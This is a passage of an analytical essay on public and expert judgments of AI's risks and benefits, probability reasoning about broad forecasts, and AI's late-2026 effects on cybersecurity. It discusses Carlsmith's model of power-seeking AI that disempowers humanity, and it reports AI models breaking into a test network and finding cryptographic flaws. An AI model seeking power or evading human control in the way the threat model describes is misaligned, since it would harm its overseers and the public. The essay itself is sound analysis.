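To test the first prediction, the psychologists had 54 first-year students at the University of Western Australia rate the risk and benefit of 23 items, ranging from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half of the students had 5.2 seconds to rate each item, after which the computer beeped until they answered. For each item, the psychologists calculated the correlation between the risk and benefit ratings. Correlations run from −1 to +1, where 0 means no relation and a negative value means that students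 who rated the item more beneficial tended to rate it less risky. The mean correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under pressure and 0.07 without.

Students tended to rate the items with higher benefits as lower in risk, with a correlation of −0.75 even among those who had no time limit. Some of that correlation reflects real differences between the items, since cigarettes are both more dangerous and less useful than solar power. Comparing different students' ratings of the same item rules out this explanation, because the facts about the item are the same for all of them.

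The evidence that hurry strengthens the effect is suggestive but not strong. The study was small, and the students who could take as long as they liked spent at most about five and a half seconds on each item, roughly a second more than the hurried students. A second analysis, which looked at each student's ratings across the items, gave mean correlations of −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

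In the test of the second prediction, just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read texts of only one kind, describing high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The low-risk text on nuclear power covered its safety record, the federal regulators at every plant, and the claim that the Three Mile Island accident harmed nobody's health. It did not mention any benefits of nuclear power. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of the benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

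Individual responses varied a lot around these averages. The text changed the rating it was about in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials. Within that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time, and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. The affect heuristic is therefore a tendency with many exceptions, and many people can learn that something is safer without concluding that it is more useful.

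More than twenty years later, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this second experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from Britain. The table shows the average change, on the ten-point scale, in the rating that the text did *not* discuss.

| What the text described | Predicted effect | Average change |
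|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The fourth failed because texts that convinced people the benefits were low did not make them see more danger. There was a hint of the same failure in the original results, where the only two of the twelve averages that didn't fit the predictions also came from low-benefit texts. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may be too dull to change how anyone feels, or that people may know that useless things are seldom very dangerous.

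If the pattern carries over to AI, critics who warn that AI is dangerous also make it seem less useful, but critics who dismiss it as useless hype do not make it seem more dangerous. It is less clear what happens when an audience hears about great benefits and great dangers together, as it does from Amodei or Hassabis. The replication included 192 people who read about both, but the researchers reasonably left them out of the analysis. When a text changes both ratings directly, nobody can tell whether a change in one also affected the other.

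### A feeling or a net judgment

Both teams changed what people read and recorded their answers, but neither showed that the reading affected those answers by changing people's feelings. Efendic and colleagues state that other mechanisms could produce the same results.

The main rival explanation is that people report a net judgment. When a researcher asks how beneficial nuclear power is, a person may answer how beneficial it is after allowing for the dangers. Suppose someone privately scores the benefit at 8 and the danger at 4, and subtracts half the danger score before answering. They report a benefit of 6. If they then read a frightening text and raise their danger score to 6, they report a benefit of 5, even though they still privately score the benefit at 8. On this account, people are answering a slightly different question from the one they were asked, rather than making a mistake.

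Finucane and colleagues put people under time pressure partly to rule out the rival explanation, that people weigh benefits against dangers and report the net result. Weighing takes effort, so people in a hurry should do less of it and their ratings should become less opposed. Instead, the ratings became more opposed. This is weak evidence against the rival explanation, because the sample was small and people may have formed a net opinion of cigarettes or pesticides years ago that they can recall in a moment. The failed prediction about low benefits doesn't favor either explanation, because both imply it. If people learn that a technology has less benefit, they should rate it as more dangerous whether they are reporting its net danger or how they feel about it.

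Many people may also take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case the researchers were asking the same question twice. However, the two ratings were more strongly opposed among Americans who reported a more pleasant mood, which fits the idea that people rely more on shortcuts when they feel good. That comparison is limited because few of the Americans reported a bad mood. Feeling probably plays some part, but it is unclear how large.

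The two explanations imply different beliefs about AI. If a feeling produces both answers, someone who is excited about AI really does think it safer than they otherwise would. If people are reporting a net judgment, they may expect both great benefit and great danger without the survey showing it. Some polls ask only for a net judgment. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians surveyed said the risks outweigh the benefits and 34% said the opposite, compared with 52% and 45% two years earlier. A person who expects AI to cure most diseases but fears a one-in-three chance of catastrophe could well choose the same answer as a person who expects no benefit from AI and no harm worse than spam.

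### How people rate AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) examines the same opposition for AI. In the study, 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts each rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as creating many jobs, driving cars or considering humans a threat. They rated each statement for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. In both groups, people who saw more benefit saw less risk, but the correlation was weaker among the experts (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64).

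They also estimated how people combine benefit and risk into an overall verdict. For the experts, benefit counted 3.19 times as much as risk, and for the public 1.95 times as much. Benefit had a similar weight in both groups, so most of the difference comes from risk, which lowered experts' opinions of a scenario much less than the public's. An expert may therefore call something risky without opposing it.

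It isn't clear why the experts' ratings were less opposed than the public's. Perhaps people who know a subject can consult facts about each scenario and rely less on a general feeling. Extra time to think doesn't explain the difference, since the experts spent about nine and a half minutes on the survey and the public spent nearly ten.

Some of the correlation may also arise because people rated different statements. A person whose fifteen statements happened to include AI destroying humanity and AI deciding about our death would sensibly report more risk and less benefit than a person who drew statements about better health. The results are also fairly old and local. The experts came largely from Germany and the Netherlands, and Petrova (2026) points out in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the researchers collected the data in early 2023,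 when ChatGPT had just set off a wave of news coverage.

Many people can see both benefit and danger in a technology even when their ratings of the two are negatively correlated. Imagine three people who rate AI's benefit and risk out of ten. The first gives 9 and 7, the second 8 and 8, and the third 7 and 9. The correlation is −1, the most negative possible, yet all three think AI is both very beneficial and very risky. The German study found something similar. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts' average ratings were +19 for risk and +15 for benefit, so as a group they judged these developments somewhat risky and somewhat useful. The public's averages were +35 and −5, but it too rated some scenarios high on both, giving self-driving cars +36 for risk and +22 for benefit. Brauner and colleagues call it "entirely plausible" for someone to see a development as both highly beneficial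 and highly risky, and suspect that people line up the two judgments to avoid the discomfort of mixed feelings.

In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues sorted 2,700 American adults into groups by their views of AI's risks and benefits together. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe a 2025 survey in which Bao and others did the same for 2,352 AI scientists. Of the scientists, 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. This view, which sounds contradictory, was the most common one among the scientists and twice as common as a simply positive view of AI.

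A newer American survey, reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), also asked about risk and benefit separately. Of the 2,519 adults surveyed in October 2025, 85.6% thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society and 75.0% thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial. These figures add up to 160.6%, so at least 60% of respondents must have said both. But only 48.6% chose one of the top two steps of the scale for risk, and only 25.5% did for benefit. Those figures add up to less than 100%, so it is possible in principle that no one chose a top step for both.

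The age groups are more revealing. Of those aged 26 to 35, 52.7% put the risk in the top two steps and 30.5% the benefit. Both figures fall with age, to 44.1% and 20.0% among people of 65 and over. This is what one would expect if younger adults mainly foresaw a larger change, since a larger change leaves room for more of both. (The youngest group, aged 18 to 25, doesn't fit. It was the most worried of all, at 57.4%, but only 23.6% of it expected a large benefit.)

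### Researchers who give both extremes a chance

People can answer a rating scale from a general feeling, but this is harder when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes. In October 2023, a survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences to do this for five long-run outcomes for humanity. The outcomes ranged from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The survey asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

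Of those researchers, 64% gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. Most (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these net optimists, or about a third of everyone who answered, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. The median researcher gave a 10% chance to the best outcome and 5% to the worst.

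The format discourages people from giving weight to both extremes, because every point they give to one outcome has to come from the others. But it also encourages them to put a little in each of the five boxes, and someone who gave only 1% to each extreme counts towards the 64%. The figures with a 5% threshold are safer to rely on.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in this survey and later regretted it, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would come about. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking experts for probabilities treats them as if they could see the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Van Erven's complaint is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger. The second objection is less convincing here, because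 the question had each researcher divide their belief among several outcomes and so recorded a good deal of uncertainty. The researchers' numbers don't have to be accurate to show that informed people hold both expectations at once.

The 4,260 AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed in the summer of 2024 sounded much calmer. Of these, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and only 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. When asked for their biggest worry, 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use or misinformation. These answers are consistent with the earlier ones, because a researcher can think the benefits outweigh the risks, worry mostly about misinformation, and still give extinction a 5% chance.

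The same study's comparison of researchers with the British public is also hard to explain by a single overall feeling about AI. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, against 36% of the public in a 2023 government survey. Despite this difference, both groups most often chose the same three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. However, the two surveys covered different countries, and a ranking of harms is weak evidence of how bad people think each one is.

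The 2023 results show what researchers thought then, and their opinions change. The average chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, the organisation ran the survey again in 2024 and would soon publish the results. AI has changed so much since 2023 that the old percentages are not a reliable measure of the field's present view.

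### How much the sense of contradiction should count

If the affect heuristic is as real as the experiments suggest, people will tend to feel that a prediction of both great benefit and great danger from any technology is wrong, even when it is right, as it was about uranium. The feeling is therefore about as likely when a technology really is both as when it isn't. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it should barely change the probability of the claim.

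That removes one reason to doubt the claim that AI could be both world-transforming and dangerous, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe it, because many false claims also sound wrong. If a company announced that its new toothpaste would end all disease and might also wipe out humanity, the affect heuristic could explain part of people's disbelief, but they would still be right not to believe it.

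The same shortcut can mislead people who already have strong feelings about AI. Enthusiasts are likely to underestimate the danger, and people who dread AI are likely to underestimate the benefits. But the experiments describe averages, so we can't use them to conclude that Andreessen plays down the danger because he loves the technology, or that Yampolskiy ignores the benefits because he fears it. Either may have reached his view by argument, and his feelings don't determine whether his arguments are good.

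People can do more about the bias in themselves. If hurrying makes it worse, they can estimate the benefit and the danger of AI slowly and on separate occasions, each time using evidence that bears only on the one they are estimating. They can also write down the first estimate before starting the second, so they notice if a frightening article about cyberattacks has made them less hopeful about medicine.

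## Whether a prediction about everything at once is less likely to be true

Even someone with no strong feelings about AI can object that people who expect it to transform the world predict too much. A forecast that AI will transform security, the economy, human thought and culture is wrong if any one of those four predictions is wrong. It must therefore be less probable than a forecast about security alone, and the sceptic concludes that a forecast about everything deserves very little belief.

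The sceptic is right that the broad forecast is less probable than the narrow one. But it might be only slightly less probable, or only one-eighth as probable, and we can't tell which from the argument so far.

### The conjunction rule

The probability that two things are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

The probability of B given A can't exceed 1, so A and B together can't be more probable than A alone. This is the conjunction rule. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) stresses that the rule holds whether or not the two events are independent. Events are independent when learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other.

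The two psychologists showed how easily people break the rule, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

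Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. They had 119 others rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes less sense, and 82% still rated the combination higher. The error rate fell to 56% when the question was which statement to bet on for $10. It was 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. They suggest that people judge how well a description fits Linda instead of how many possibilities it covers.

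Professional forecasters made a similar error. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, but the invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the less probable story more convincing.

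A story in which AI cracks military codes, which sets off an arms race, which then reshapes the economy, may feel more likely with each added link even though it becomes less likely. This should worry anyone who finds a detailed account of the AI future persuasive. The sceptic is right that adding claims to a prediction makes it less likely to be true, and that people tend to overlook this.

But the conjunction rule only sets an upper limit. If AI has a 50% chance of transforming each of four areas, the chance that it transforms all four could be anything from zero to 50%. The exact figure depends on how the areas are connected.

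### The effect of a common cause

If AI has a 50% chance of transforming each of the four areas, and the areas are independent, the chance that it transforms them all is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Most people who dismiss broad forecasts seem to have a calculation like this in mind.

Now suppose the areas share a common cause, one factor that makes several outcomes more likely together. The factor might be whether AI learns to do most of the mental work that people do, and we can give that a 50% chance. If it happens, each area has a 90% chance of transformation, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Taken singly, every area still has a 50% chance, because half of 90% plus half of 10% is 50%. But the chance of all four is now

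0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.328,

or about 33%, five times as high as before. The two sets of assumptions give these probabilities:

| Areas that AI transforms | If the areas are independent | If they share the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 33% |
| One | 25% | 15% |
| Two | 38% | 5% |
| Three | 25% | 15% |
| All four | 6% | 33% |

The average number of transformed areas is two in both columns. The common cause makes mixed outcomes rarer and the extremes more common. As a result, the chance that AI transforms *at least one* area falls from about 94% to 67%. People who believe in a common cause should therefore take more seriously both the broad forecast and the possibility that nothing much happens.

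A common cause also changes what people should conclude from early results. If the areas are independent, the chance that AI transforms the economy stays at 50% even after it transforms security. If the areas share a common cause, that chance rises to 82%, because the change in security is good evidence that the cause is present. It drops to 18% if AI fails to transform security.

Even so, 33% is less than 50%. No common cause can make a claim about all four areas more probable than the same claim about just one of them.

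### When a common cause is credible

The factor has to make a large difference in every area, so it isn't enough for AI to have some effect everywhere. If the factor raises each area's chance only to 60%, and its absence lowers it only to 40%, the chance of all four is about 8%, barely higher than if the areas were independent.

It also helps if people can observe the factor separately from its supposed effects, because otherwise "common cause" may just be another name for the forecast. AI meets this condition fairly well, since researchers can test what a system is able to do before anyone uses it. It's also easy to explain how one ability would matter in several areas. A system that reads, writes, plans and programs better than people could use much the same skill to find flaws in military software, do paid office work, advise people on what to believe and write novels.

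The best reason to doubt that the areas are as closely linked as in the example is that each has its own obstacles. Hospitals need regulators' permission, and readers may prefer novels written by people. If such obstacles cut each area's chance of being transformed by capable enough AI from 90% to 70%, the chance that all four are transformed falls from 33% to 12%. Transforming one area can also make transforming another less likely. If AI transformed security, for example, alarm about AI weapons might lead governments to restrict AI in general, including its economic uses. Andreessen thinks something like this happened to nuclear power.

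Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. 58% wrongly chose the combination. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, only 29% made the mistake. A causal link makes a combination seem more probable than it is, so people who hear of a plausible common cause may overcorrect, and go from discounting a prediction too much for its breadth to not discounting it at all.

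### How earlier technologies spread

General-purpose technologies are evidence that one cause can transform many sectors. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, named the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as likely examples. Such a technology is, by their definition, a common cause of change across sectors. A better electric motor, for example, helps the makers of lifts, refrigerators and trams at once, even though they have little else in common.

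This shows that one source can cause very broad change, but not how often a promising technology does so. Economists put steam and electricity on the list after both technologies had spread. A list of candidates drawn up in 1955, when von Neumann had high hopes for atomic energy, would surely have included the nuclear reactor. The examples also concern sectors of the economy, which probably have more in common with one another than the economy has with art or religion.

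The histories of steam power, electricity and computers give little support to the idea that a technology changes everything at the same time. Steam engines pumped water out of mines early in the eighteenth century, drove cotton mills from the 1780s and pulled passenger trains from the 1820s. Electricity carried telegrams in the 1840s and lit city streets and homes in the 1880s, but most American farms still had none in the mid-1930s. Computers broke codes and calculated the paths of shells in the 1940s, reached banks in the 1950s and 1960s, and became common in homes only towards the end of the century.

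In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared how electricity and information technology spread through the American economy. They date the electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and the information technology era from 1971, with the second era still under way when they wrote. Information technology looked more dynamic, with more patents and a continuing steep fall in prices, but they found that electrification had spread faster, and more evenly and broadly across sectors. So rapid improvement in a technology doesn't guarantee that it will spread quickly or evenly. This matters for AI because people often infer how it will spread from how fast it is improving.

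Economists have also modeled gradual spread. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, sectors adopt the technology one after another, and each adoption starts its own two-phase cycle. A period of sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence.

"AI will transform every area eventually" and "AI will transform every area at once" are therefore very different claims. Suppose a technology is certain to transform four areas within fifty years. Each transformation is equally likely to happen in any of the five decades, independently of the others. The chance that the technology transforms all four areas within the first thirty years is 13%, and the chance that it transforms all four in the same decade is under 1%.

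A forecaster who predicts change everywhere at once needs a common cause that would make the changes happen together. Two features of AI might provide one. People can use it on computers and phones they already own, so it doesn't have to wait for new wiring to each farm, as electricity did, and the same new model can reach banks, armies and film studios on the same day. But organisations will still differ in how long they take to trust AI and reorganise around it, as factories did when they took up electric motors. The history of general-purpose technologies supports an undated forecast that AI will change most areas of life well, but gives much less support to Hassabis's forecast of something ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution.

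### The multiple-stage fallacy

Sceptics can also set the probability too low when a prediction depends on a long list of conditions. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the forecaster behind the Technological Richter Scale, gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He reasoned that Trump had to pass through six stages, from an early free-for-all to the endgame at the convention, with at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances together gives about 1.6%.

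By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures, his chance of passing the last two should then have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy*. According to the entry, 2% may still have been a reasonable estimate in advance. The likelier mistake was to think that Trump would still face even odds at each remaining stage after winning four. A candidate who keeps winning is probably popular, and popularity helps at every stage. The four areas show the same pattern. With the common cause, the first area has a 50% chance of changing, the second has an 82% chance once the first has changed, the third 89% once the first two have, and the fourth 90% once the first three have.

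Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and one of the best-known people who expect it to cause a catastrophe, named the multiple stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his explanation of it. Yudkowsky says people multiply the probabilities of the stages without assuming at each one that the earlier stages happened, and even those who try to assume this don't adjust their estimates enough. They also overlook other routes to the same result. And they prefer to give middling probabilities, so anyone can make a claim look improbable by listing enough stages. The dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of a claim whose correct probability is 90%, divided into 24 parts that must all be true. Someone who gives each part 95%, which sounds generous, and multiplies them gets only 29%. To get 90%, they would have to give each part about 99.6%,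 which sounds absurdly confident.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should estimate probabilities this way. Kaufman disagreed, partly because Yudkowsky had held up one of Kaufman's estimates, of whether freezing the dead will allow their revival, as a terrible example. Kaufman replied that he had made each figure conditional on the earlier ones and had hoped for a higher answer. Businesses also routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the share who get through each step, and this works better than guessing the total. Kaufman granted that it is very hard to imagine that several surprising things have happened and judge the next one from there. He seems right about the method. The multiplication is valid, and the errors come from the numbers people put in.

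### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known staged estimate of AI risk comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written when he was a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He estimated how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He gave six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises being true.

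| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
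| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith treated the result as very tentative, writing that the premises were too imprecise for real forecasting and that low and high inputs gave estimates from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He invited readers to substitute their own figures. Someone who now takes the first two premises for granted and keeps his figures for the other four gets about 10%.

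Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain give each stage about 50%, which pushes the answer for n stages towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's figure falls between them. For a three-premise version of the argument, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes a 77% chance of catastrophe. His quick figures for the six-premise version came to 69%. His opinion of AI hadn't changed between the two calculations, so the eight-point drop came from the extra stages alone.

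Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection, and his three-premise version gave the same 5% as the six-premise version. That is only weak evidence against the objection, because he deliberately kept his figures consistent and was by then used to the six premises.

Poor conditioning could have halved Carlsmith's estimate, as an invented example shows. Suppose he thought advanced AI was equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Suppose also that the third, fourth and fifth premises have chances of 70%, 90% and 70% if it is hard, and 10%, 40% and 10% if it is easy. The averages are exactly his 40%, 65% and 40%. Multiplying these averages with his figures for the other premises gives 5% for the whole argument, but working out the hard and easy cases separately and averaging the results gives 11%. The example doesn't show that he made this error, and he did try to condition. He wrote, for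 instance, that the chance of a very damaging failure goes up a lot once the earlier premises hold.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on several conditions, while survival needed only one of them to fail. He gave a reversed example in which humanity survives only if all of three conditions hold: it has at least twenty years to prepare, making AI safe turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers handle the problem seriously and competently. Someone who gives these moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. Assigning moderate probabilities to each condition therefore makes catastrophe likely in this version, though it made catastrophe improbable in Carlsmith's.

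Carlsmith answered that humanity might well survive without all three. If the chance of survival is 40% when at least one condition is missing, the total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 54%. He added that some claims do require many things to happen, such as the claim that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. In such cases, it is right to multiply the probabilities. Where one factor connects the stages, he would make it a separate premise. But he doubted that the connections were very strong here, since how hard AI is to control has no obvious bearing on how soon it arrives.

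Carlsmith seems to have the better argument about method, but Soares may still be right that the number was too low. Deciding that would take evidence about how hard AI is to control, which rearranging the premises can't supply. For instance, *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from the ways humanity might survive instead of the steps to disaster. Any one of its stories is enough for survival, so destruction still requires several things to happen together, as it does in Carlsmith's approach, because every story has to fail.

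A staged estimate also covers only the route it describes. Carlsmith therefore called his figure a lower bound and added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit his premises. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says more generally that one must add the probability of outcomes outside the staged route, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power, unless one assumes it is zero. The formula in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) requires transformative AI and then an AI takeover, after which a failure at either of two further stages is enough for doom. If all four probabilities are 50%, the formula gives 19%, while a chain requiring all four would give 6%.

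Adding routes can lead to the opposite error, which a post on the Effective Altruism Forum calls a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who lists ten routes to disaster, gives each a 10% chance and treats them as independent will calculate a 65% chance of at least one happening. If all ten depend on the same unlikely breakthrough, the true figure could be close to 10%.

### A test for broad claims

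A broad forecast is worth taking seriously if the forecaster can name a mechanism that the areas share, and can say how large a change they expect in each area and by what date. If no shared mechanism is given, the changes have to be treated as roughly independent, so the probability that they all happen is roughly the product of their separate probabilities. The forecast needs to specify the size of each change because nearly every technology changes nearly everything a little, which would make a vague forecast too easy to fulfil. It also needs dates so that readers can tell whether the changes are supposed to happen at the same time or just eventually.

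Here is what a forecast that meets the test might look like. The mechanism is that AI does most desk-based mental work better and more cheaply than people. (The thresholds are only illustrations.)

| Area | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Security | AI agents, without human direction, carry out most successful break-ins to government networks | 2030 |
| The economy | World output grows by more than 6% a year for three years running | 2035 |
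| Human thought | Most adults in rich countries consult an AI before any major medical, legal or financial decision | 2035 |
| Culture | People spend more hours on films, books and music made mainly by AI than on those made mainly by people | 2040 |

Someone could believe the mechanism and still reject the prediction in one row, perhaps because they think audiences will always want human singers. They could also give all four predictions a high probability and expect the changes to be terrible.

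If people still carry out most of the break-ins in 2030, a forecaster who tied the four areas to one cause should lower the other three probabilities as well as the one for security, unless something specific to security explains the miss. A forecaster who lowers only the security probability without such an explanation was treating the areas as independent, and should have multiplied their probabilities on that basis.

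## What AI had changed by late 2026 in security, the economy, thought and culture

If one mechanism is going to transform security, the economy, thought and culture, each should already show some sign of it. By December 2026 each did, but the quality of the evidence varies widely. Nearly all the most startling numbers come from tests of what AI can do. Figures for how widely it is used are usually smaller and harder to interpret.

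### Security

Amodei fears that AI will help attackers, and Andreessen expects it to help defenders. Both can now point to evidence.

The most striking evidence of AI's ability to attack networks comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive research, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. AISI had planted a route for the models to find in earlier tests, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

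The models began on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. They had to recover a scrambled form of the password that controls the research division's Windows machines, without being told how. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

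AISI gives many reasons not to take this as proof that AI can break into any company. Automated software protected the machines, but no person or AI was on duty to respond to an attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' password protections, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models appear to be inside the network already. The lack of defenders probably matters most, since a competent team would have many chances to notice an intruder experimenting on its network for 15 hours. The disabled safeguards are less reassuring, because anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it, and Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. He also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies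 Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

A year earlier, AISI reported that models succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. No model got through AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

AI has also found a mathematical weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures. These signatures let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, with occasional guidance from one non-specialist researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

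HAWK's security rests on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the grid if they could find it efficiently, but didn't know whether that was possible for HAWK's grid. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery did no damage. The outcome could have been much worse if a hostile government had obtained the attack after banks and browsers adopted HAWK.

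### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same skill to repair software before anyone attacks it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important programs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of the work. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that by July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds.

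Repairs have lagged badly in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public records listed 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2 (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Anthropic had reported 4,866 of them to maintainers, and 217 were recorded as fixed. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports 629 confirmed patches out of 5,087 flaws at the end of November, or about one in eight.

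Some of the reports are also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Correct reports can be a burden too. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security messages a month. By August it was receiving roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

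Garrity thinks the results fall well short of the publicity. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 442 officially catalogued flaws that Anthropic found, of which attackers are known to have used two. These figures are fair evidence that Glasswing had not already made the internet safe, but weaker evidence that the flaws didn't matter, because a defensive programme aims to find flaws before attackers use them.

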